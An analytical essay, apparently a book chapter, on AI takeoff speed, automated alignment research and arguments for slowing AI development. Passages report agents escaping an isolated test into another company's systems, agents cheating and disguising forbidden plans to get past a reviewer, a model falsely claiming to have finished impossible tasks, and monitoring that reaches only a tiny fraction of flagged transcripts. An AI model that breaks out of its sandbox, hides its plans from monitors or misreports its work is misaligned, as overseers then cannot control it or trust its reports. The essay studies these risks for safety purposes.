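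The hope that superintelligence will arrive late therefore looks weak, though nobody has refuted it. If good judgement needs an idea nobody has had yet, superintelligence could still be decades away. A Promethean can reasonably hope for this, but relying on a safety programme that would be ready only in 2050 is unwise.

### How gradual takeoff might be

Takeoff can't yet be measured directly, because it begins at roughly human level and AI systems are still below that in important ways. People instead look for signs that AI progress has started to speed itself up.

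Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rate has been fairly steady since then. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 and OpenAI's estimate of 16.4 since August 2025.

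A steady rise in the score still means very fast progress. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year is three doublings, or one every four months. The rate before April 2024 works out to one every seven or eight months. People who fear a sudden jump can take some comfort from the index, but it doesn't show that researchers will have much time.

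It also mostly reflects publicly available models. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved on its version of the index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

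This made some of the best evidence for a gradual takeoff out of date. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the threshold at which it had promised stronger precautions. But METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic concedes the point in its latest filing for its stock-market listing.

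There is good reason to be cautious about the doubling, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show rivals how to go faster. He may be right, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement.

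Toby Ord interprets the public part differently. One of the models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. When he allows for that, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi thinks the situation is grim, but grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

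The findings nevertheless changed the minds of some well-informed people. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had found progress only somewhat faster than before. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of at most 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and calls the METR report a big update towards superintelligence within one or two years.

The pace of progress depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, and that each step of that size doubles the speed of research. If each step is no harder than the last, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole series takes two years, though physical limits would intervene at some point. If each step is one and a half times as hard as the last, the series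 takes four years. If each step is twice as hard, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and every step takes a year.

METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration within a year, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If AI sped up half of research work twelvefold and the other half took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the whole would be only twice as fast. Self-reported gains are unreliable, but this suggests that a much faster takeoff requires AI to do the other half as well. If that half is mostly judgement, AI's poor results on METR's open-ended tasks are some reason to expect the acceleration to pause until those results improve.

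Even a steady doubling of the pace of AI progress would hurt safety research. In the earlier example, four years of serial safety work could begin only once AGI existed, and superintelligence followed two years after AGI. If AI progress doubles its speed and that safety work doesn't, the gap between AGI and superintelligence shrinks from two years to one.

### How fast AI spreads

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, the share that said yes rose from 18% to 22%, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both published in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would not pass 50% until 2031. That pace is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted than to a sudden transformation of the economy.

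The figure shows how many firms use AI but not how much they use it. A bakery that drafts its emails with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has automated a department. Spending has grown much faster. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. The share of firms using AI grew only about 1.35 times a year. Some of the revenue comes from consumers and from other countries, but a difference this large probably means existing customers are using AI far more heavily.

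The hope that AI will spread slowly has therefore held up best of the three, at least for the economy as a whole. It is also the least useful to alignment researchers, because AI companies don't have to wait for other businesses to adopt AI and have adopted their own systems very quickly. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month.

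In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that was supposed to be isolated and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents were nowhere near superintelligent and no customer had adopted them, but they still did harm outside the laboratory. This weakens a reply Narayanan and Kapoor could make, that a system shut inside a laboratory has little power over anyone.

### Would a smooth takeoff be enough?

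Some pessimists in the safety community think that even if takeoff is gradual, most humans would still die or dwindle away within ten to eighty years. They grant for the sake of argument that researchers learn useful lessons from systems of nearly human ability, the first powerful machines are fairly kind, defences catch most dangerous outbreaks, and the Earth becomes a protected zone. They assume only that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority keeps order.

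Their reasoning is evolutionary and owes much to the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and alter, so eventually some of them will want to spread as fast as possible, and their copies will want the same. This does little harm while there are unused resources for everyone. Once the solar system fills up, minds that spend any resources on protecting humans will be outcompeted by minds that don't. Hanson calls the present a "dream time" because for a few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, and people have been able to afford to be generous.

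A small advantage would matter far sooner among machines than among humans. Suppose one machine in a thousand ignores human interests, and the number of its descendants grows by 1% relative to the others in every generation. They would make up half the population after about 700 generations. That would take 17,000 years with human generations, but 27 years if machines replaced themselves every two weeks.

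But protecting humans may take almost no resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If machines gave up only that much by sparing the planet, the advantage of taking it would need hundreds of millions of years to have the same effect. The danger is greater early on, when most industry is still on Earth and humans are in the way. Later machines might also stop caring about humans by chance, even if they gained nothing from it. So the argument is a serious warning, but the estimate of ten to eighty years is little more than a guess.

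The pessimists accept that intelligent machines would probably see this competition coming and could agree to prevent it, but the machines would have to do so while those that still cared about human values were in charge. For minds that think a thousand times faster than people, a year's delay is equivalent to a thousand years of history, so the pessimists want alignment solved early in takeoff, however smooth it is.

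Their remedy has its own dangers. An authority able to stop every dangerous copy forever would need enormous power, and might also stop much harmless change. If people began building it now, today's rulers would probably control it.

The rival view is that people should correct mistakes as they appear. Someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 might have imagined trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. Any detailed plan they made for a permanently good future would surely have failed. Engineers instead made boilers safer after some exploded. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering quickly, over policies that depend on predicting superintelligence.

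Correction works when people notice a mistake, can undo it, and can respond before the next one. The pace of progress affects all three conditions, especially the last. If time horizons double every four months, a law that takes three years to pass will apply to systems that can handle tasks about 500 times as long as systems could when drafting began. With the older doubling time of seven months, the factor is about 35. Slower progress would make correction much more practical, but it would not help with a mistake that nobody can reverse, such as giving power to a system that has hidden its aims. A gradual takeoff is valuable mainly because it gives people more chances to solve alignment before they make that mistake.

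Hoping for slow progress doesn't slow it. The timing formulas assume that humanity chooses the launch date, but a forecast doesn't give anyone that choice. If FRI's experts are wrong about 2050, a researcher who relied on them can't get the missing years back. A Promethean who wants more time has to persuade developers or governments to slow down, or get more safety research done in the time available.

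## Letting AI systems do the safety research

If human researchers can't finish alignment before superintelligence arrives, AI systems might do the rest. A laboratory would build AI that is good at research but not yet dangerous, set thousands of copies to work on alignment, and use what they find to make the next system safe. This is the main alternative to slowing down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are working on it.

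### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which OpenAI would run on an enormous scale. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

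The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised 20%. We can learn a lot from this about OpenAI's priorities at the time, but not much about whether the idea works, because the AI systems of 2023 were too weak to try it.

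### Ten known faults

Leike moved to Anthropic and helped test the idea there. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents did better than human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the test to ten faults, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

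Four agents first surveyed the published research on a fault. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The agents could read each other's results. A monitor rejected any method that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used the benchmarks' own data. A method also failed if it damaged the model's general abilities.

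The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed, combined over three to five public benchmarks. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The humans covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150.

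Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts at each fault and learned from every one. This was a serious handicap for the humans, because a method that improved four benchmarks and left the fifth unchanged scored zero, and only the agents could see the zero and repair the method. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

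The agents' result is also the highest of many noisy scores. If chance typically moved a score by three points, the top score among 150 equally good methods would be about eight points too high. That is small compared with the gap in Anthropic's most striking comparison, where the agents covered 85% of the distance on deception and six human researchers averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and luck could explain a good part of that lead.

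In another test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets did about equally well, so the agents may not need an expert to suggest a method. They still relied on human ideas, since all of them had read the published research, and 98% of their methods for reducing a model's tendency to give in to users used a single published technique.

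In the result closest to the original plan, a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours aligning an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's work closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, while Anthropic's training has to deal with many other faults. The two models were also very close in ability. They are two points apart on Epoch's index, and the best models gain that much in about seven weeks.

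### Two questions without a score

All of this work aimed to improve a numerical score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without one. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data fed to a certain kind of model. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

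They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering unaided, including hundreds of experiments, and the graders liked their surveys of earlier work. But the agents lacked judgement, whereas nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

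One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. That mistake would be very dangerous in safety research, where an agent might run six tests on a model, find no hidden aims, and report that the model had no hidden aims.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had also argued publicly that AI would change the world slowly. But a second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The two studies are compatible because agents do well when they can make a hundred inexpensive attempts and see a reliable score after each, and badly when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Alignment needs both kinds of work, and nobody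 knows in what proportion.

### What the laboratories say about themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day worked by its human researchers. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of the agents' output was planning. OpenAI's later figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, were also uneven. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users.

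Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured research fully autonomously.

These figures come from the companies' own internal records, which outsiders can't check, and both companies gain from looking advanced. The figures also measure activity more than progress. Still, the lack of full autonomy is not reassuring, because AI could speed up research substantially long before it takes over the whole job, as METR pointed out in its review of Anthropic's February risk report.

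### The ratio that matters

An agent that can run alignment experiments can also run experiments on making AI more capable. Suppose alignment needs twenty more years of research at today's pace and superintelligence is ten years away. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, alignment needs four years and superintelligence is two years away, so alignment research still has only half the time it needs. To finish first, it would have to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities research.

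The useful question is how much AI helps safety research compared with everything else, and there is little evidence on it. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. If that difference lasts, safety's share should grow as AI takes over more of the work, though at 12% capabilities research would still get about seven times as much. Anthropic classed work as capabilities research if it served both purposes equally, so the true safety shares may be somewhat higher. Computing power is also a poor measure of effort, because a good safety idea may take little of it to test.

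At OpenAI, recorded contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research category. The company attributed the rise to hiring and to staff moving from other work. The increase is welcome and shows that a company can expand safety research by reassigning people, but it gives little evidence of which kind of research AI speeds up more.

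Capabilities research may gain more from AI agents than alignment research does, because agents are best at improving a numerical score and much capabilities research consists of doing that. Kirgis and colleagues caution that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of frontier development is this kind of work. If most of it is, the weakness shown by their two rejections would hold back alignment more than capabilities.

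### Why safety results are harder to check

People can check an agent's claim to have made a model better at mathematics by giving the model new problems and counting the right answers. There is no such test for a claim that a superintelligence is aligned, so researchers have to measure something else, such as its honesty in an artificial situation, and then judge how well the result indicates whether it is aligned. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that human judgement of this kind is often wrong in systematic ways. They assume throughout that the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

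Training can make the errors harder to see. If people reward an agent for research that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for hidden aims and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can infer that it is being tested. Current models also sometimes misreport their work. When given a set of impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed 29% of the time that it had finished.

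Combining many results can also create false confidence if the studies share errors. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption about how models work that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in ten. Studies by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, so a thousand more of them might add almost no evidence.

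In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this would happen in time for alignment.

### When people are the slow part

Even if AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, the time people need to check results can determine which advances faster. In this invented example, checking takes longer for safety research because people have to judge what each result means, while capabilities results are checked mostly with benchmarks.

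| | Alignment | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Research at today's pace | 6 years | 11 years |
| Human checking | 4 years | 1 year |
| Total today | 10 years | 12 years |
| Total if research is 5 times faster | 5.2 years | 3.2 years |
| Total if research is 20 times faster | 4.3 years | 1.6 years |

Without AI's help, alignment is ready two years before superintelligence, but if AI makes research five times faster, alignment is ready two years after. Even faster safety research wouldn't close the gap, because checking alone takes four years. For alignment to be ready first, people would have to more than halve the checking time or delay superintelligence by more than two years.

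The example may be too gloomy about capabilities, because human checking slows that work too. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. But a company in a hurry can let AI review more of the code and see whether the product still works. It has no equally good test of whether a safety argument still holds.

People at Anthropic already read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts its monitoring flags. In August, the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. One of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. If each flagged transcript took half an hour to read, reading them all would require 1,250 full-time reviewers, about twice the number of people who worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025.

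### Trusting the researcher

The plan also requires people to rely on research by systems whose alignment is in question. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating affected the reported methods. Anthropic is fairly confident that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

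Groups of agents may need closer monitoring than single agents. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. An automated research programme would consist largely of such teams.

Small risks also accumulate, because each system would help approve its successor. If each generation had a 2% chance of wrongly approving the next, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten generations would be about 18%. After the first wrong approval, a misaligned system would be doing the safety research.

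### The optimists' case

Wen and colleagues say that alignment already has far more promising ideas than people to try them. If that's right, cheap agents could help a lot even without good judgement. Humans could choose the questions and build the tests, agents could try hundreds of methods, and humans could examine the few that worked. Chen and colleagues recommend roughly this division of labour. Their evidence justifies investing heavily in this approach now for faults that people can already measure.

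But subtler faults take longer to measure. Chen and colleagues expect some to appear only when an agent works for days, and they worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. In their experiment, five agents could make about 150 attempts to fix a fault in two days. If each attempt took three days instead of half an hour, the same search would take three months. And when a fault is so new or rare that no benchmark exists for it, an agent has no score to improve.

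Optimists can answer that AI will also help check the research. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noticed many of the faults that the human experts did, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The AI reviewers also buried the worst problems among minor ones. If the reviewer and the researcher are versions of the same model, they may miss the same faults.

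Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments in which people with no expertise judge difficult research with AI help, on questions where experts already know the answer. If AI help made the judges much more accurate, it could shorten human checking without making it worse. A laboratory that wants to rely on automated safety research should already be running such tests.

Another argument is that each system only has to align a successor slightly more capable than itself, rather than align a superintelligence in one step. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 gives this some support. But small steps help only if people have the ability and the time to detect a failure before taking the next step, and they have less time when AI speeds up its own development.

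OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" progress in safety will keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown at about the same time as the company published its figures on faster research. It is consistent to want both faster research and a slowdown. In the example with research five times faster, a pause of a little over two years would let people finish checking the safety work before superintelligence arrived, and alignment would be ready in about five years instead of ten. A Promethean should therefore want AI to do as much safety research as people can check, and want a slowdown long enough for them to check it.

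## Slowing down on purpose, from a 2022 proposal to the 2026 pauses

If people need more time to check safety research, developers have to slow down, and for years hardly anyone in AI safety worked openly on getting them to do so. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people were willing to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness but thought it hopelessly ambitious to ask others not to build a dangerous one. She tentatively guessed that slowing down was right, and she wanted people to hold the idea to the same standard as alignment research, where they treated enormous difficulties as a reason to work harder.

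### Restraint without a treaty

Grace uses "slowing down" to mean reducing the general speed of AI progress, moving people and money from dangerous work to safer work, or halting a kind of work until there is good evidence that it is safe. A Promethean who wants proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence is asking for such a halt.

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or distaste, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. These examples count against the common assumption that somebody will build anything profitable sooner or later. Biologists who were learning to splice DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then wrote rules for continuing it. Hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of humans, though a country might gain from it and there is apparently no explicit agreement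 against it. A man in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison for it.

Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

The list is good evidence that people can choose which technologies to pursue, but AI is a harder case than most of the examples. A country that edited embryos would wait decades for any benefit, while AI companies already earn large revenues and governments see AI as a source of power. One of her examples also complicates her case, because it shows that caution can hold back even a technology people badly need. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people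 a year worldwide.

Grace thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a world treaty that everyone is tempted to break. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Similarly, accurate information would largely take the place of a treaty if it convinced developers that a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill them. Social pressure and cooperation among scientists can also help. In the 1940s, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept nuclear research from Germany by having journals delay publication while recording who had discovered what.

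She also guesses that convincing the ten most relevant AI laboratory leaders would bring "a decent slow-down", though she admits she has little evidence. Even one extra year could be valuable, because alliances between countries shift and public opinion can change quickly, as it did when Covid-19 spread in February 2020. The events of 2026 partly tested her guess about the laboratory leaders.

### Would a pause store up a jump?

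Bostrom's 2026 paper lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, including overhang. If AI development stops but chips and algorithms keep improving, developers will have far more to work with when the pause ends. AI could then advance explosively, and people would have had no practice living with the intermediate systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until someone could build superintelligence on a home computer.

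The size of the jump depends on how much algorithms and chips improve during the pause. Suppose that large training runs stop for five years, that better algorithms still cut the computing power a model needs by a factor of three each year, and that a dollar still buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year. A company that spent its old budget at the end of the pause would get about 1,300 times as much effective computing power. But a pause could slow both kinds of progress, because researchers often need large experiments to find better algorithms, and chipmakers invest less when their biggest customers stop buying. If the yearly gains fell to 1.5 times for algorithms and 1.2 times for chips, the jump would be about nineteenfold.

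Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a long freeze that covers only training runs. Regulators could limit the damage by raising the permitted size of runs in steps, though companies would press them to go faster. The objection is much weaker against short pauses. At the faster rates, a six-month pause creates an overhang of one doubling, and an eleven-day pause creates one of about 4%. Slowing chips, algorithms and training together would create no overhang, but nobody has a practical way to do that.

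Grace considers some related arguments for speed. Releasing each advance promptly may make progress smoother, and if total spending can only grow so fast, rushing now might force a slower pace later. She finds these arguments plausible but thinks they could all favor either speeding up or slowing down.

### Rivals who carry on

The most common objection is that if careful people stop, reckless people will build superintelligence first. Grace examines it with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to spend one unit on building. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units of property, so building is better whatever the other player does.

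With AI, building may also destroy everything both players own. If the chance of this is 50%, a player who builds alone loses one unit on average, while the player who holds back loses ten. If both build, each loses six on average, and if neither builds, neither loses anything. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, and mutual restraint is stable if each can trust the other to keep to it.

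The same payoffs determine what a player should do at other levels of risk. The lower row of the table shows what happens if the winner takes two units from the loser instead of ten.

| What the loser of the race gives up | Build if the rival holds back | Build if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units, as bad as destruction | Only if the risk is below 45% | Only if the risk is below 90% |
| 2 units | Only if the risk is below 8% | Only if the risk is below 50% |

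These numbers are all invented, but they show that the case for racing depends heavily on how bad losing would be. A person who thinks a rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny should be willing to race at much higher risk than someone who expects to live tolerably well under a foreign company's AI.

The game gives every builder the same risk, so it leaves out one good argument for racing. If a careful company's launch carried a 10% risk and would prevent a rival's launch with a 40% risk, the company would have a strong reason to go first. But a company that hurries has less time to be careful, so its risk may rise towards its rival's. Grace also points out that one side's safety research can make the other side's system safer. A company that fears its rivals might therefore do more good by publishing safety methods than by trying to launch first.

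Countries may have more in common than talk of a race suggests. Very different cultures were similarly cautious about many of the technologies on Grace's list. She also notes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

### Rules that bind the wrong people

Grace takes a related worry from the blogger Scott Alexander, that criticism and regulation mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies. A rule for "companies building AGI" would bind laboratories that admit to building it and have safety teams, but could miss a firm that calls the same product a business tool. Bostrom fears "safety theater", in which companies put their effort into paperwork without reducing the real risks.

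Grace replies that regulators don't need to understand a technology to slow it down. People who don't understand a technology write rules that slow it down every day, usually by accident, because obstructing a complicated activity is easier than making it go well. This is probably true, but it only answers the objection that regulation would fail to slow AI. A clumsy rule can slow safety research as much as other AI work, or more if the safety teams are the ones who obey it. A limit on computing power is harder to evade by renaming a product, because inspectors can count chips without deciding what they are for.

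Bostrom mentions that a moratorium could also restrain the wrong people if it stops civilian laboratories but exempts national security. Research may then move to the military, where there is less public scrutiny, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less skill in alignment. A Promethean should probably prefer no moratorium to one with that exemption, unless the military projects are far behind the civilian ones.

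### Barnett, Belrose and the police state

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up AI, and thinks the case for slowing AI rests on many questionable factual assumptions. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* reports that he and Nora Belrose, another critic of a long ban, fear that enforcing one would require a global police state. Research could move to countries with weaker rules, and algorithms might improve until people could build AGI on a personal computer. Governments would then have to watch everyone who owned one.

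The danger grows the longer the ban lasts. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 400 in five years, which would still fill a room that inspectors could find, and only two in ten years.

AI Impacts replies that restrictions on other technologies haven't led to a police state. This is more reassuring about a short or moderate pause than about a ban lasting decades. Enriching uranium still takes a large plant eighty years after Hiroshima, and a plant can't be downloaded the way software can. Barnett and Belrose therefore have a good argument for keeping any halt short, or for restricting algorithm research early, though that has dangers of its own. Their argument is much weaker against a pause of a year or two, because the relevant computers would still be enormous.

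People who want faster development can also point to the people who would die during a delay, about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. But even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from its first day, a year's delay would save more existing people than it lost if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Bostrom's timing formula counts each year of delay as a 2.5% loss because it assumes the same yearly risk of death for everyone alive now, but for a delay of only a year or two, the actual death rate is the better guide. The case for haste therefore requires fair confidence that an extra year would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

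### Stopping too early, or for ever

Bostrom worries that if a pause came too soon, people would find it pointless and refuse to pause again later. Calls for a pause could also go unheeded without any disaster following, and the people who made them would lose credibility. The open letter of March 2023 is a fair test of that second fear. It asked for a six-month pause, no leading company paused, and no catastrophe followed. Yet a stricter demand in 2025 attracted tens of thousands of signatures, so the letter's failure doesn't seem to have discredited the cause.

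The opposite fear is that people will never end a pause. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but at the last moment always prefers to wait another minute. Governments could do the same each time a launch date arrived. The delay could also continue without such inconsistency. The people with power over the launch at any given time might be neither very old nor very sick, and so might prefer to wait a few decades. By then, similar people with the same preference would have replaced them.

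Grace finds the idea that AI research would never restart so "wild" that she suspects she is missing part of the reasoning. Her own examples suggest that she is, since the ban on strep A trials lasted about thirty years and human cloning has never begun. Restraint seems to last longest where a technology disgusts people or where those who would benefit are scattered and unorganised. AI has rich, well-organised supporters, so a permanent ban looks unlikely unless the campaign for it makes the idea of superintelligence shameful, a possibility Bostrom raises.

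A very long pause would also leave humanity exposed to whatever else might destroy it. AI Impacts doubts that any of the other dangers it considers has close to a 50% chance of causing death or dystopia in the next hundred years, and would not accept a 20% risk of extinction from AI, which is Alexander's estimate, to avoid them. The comparison is reasonable if the choice is between launching now and waiting a century, but Prometheans mostly want something in between.

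### Who does the stopping

The danger of a pause depends a good deal on who imposes it. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use up its lead on safety work. He says a competitor who finds the safety case convincing might then stop too, perhaps with some encouragement from its government. But a developer that isn't clearly ahead has no lead to use for safety work.

A national moratorium can last longer, and its supporters don't have to trust a company to hold back. It also brings more bureaucracy, a greater risk that officials misuse the technology while others can't have it, and a greater chance of lasting too long. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that came from specialists' practical advice would be easier to end than one that came from mass hostility to AI. He sees theoretical advantages in a rule that allows AGI once it meets safety standards, but doubts anyone could write the standards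 precisely enough.

An international ban that covered armies as well as companies would remove the military exemption. But if it worked, development could not continue anywhere, so a mistaken ban would be very hard to escape. If it worked badly, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries, and governments might come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

Bostrom also describes a smaller agreement, which seems the most promising of these options. If American and Chinese projects were equally close to building something dangerous, neither would have a lead to use up. Both could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres stood idle. This would be much simpler to administer than a permanent treaty, and the overhang would be small. The delay would be short, but it would show whether each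 side could trust the other to stop.

### Amodei's change of emphasis

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it untenable to halt AI or slow it substantially. He argued that the method for building powerful AI is too simple to contain, and that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. But he saw room for a modest slowdown, in which democracies could deny chips to their rivals and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. This is close to Bostrom's idea of a developer using up its lead, applied to a group of countries.

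In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with Amodei's essay, and it is more honest than a promise the company didn't expect to keep. But in a close race, when haste is most dangerous, a policy like this allows every company to cite its competitors as a reason to continue.

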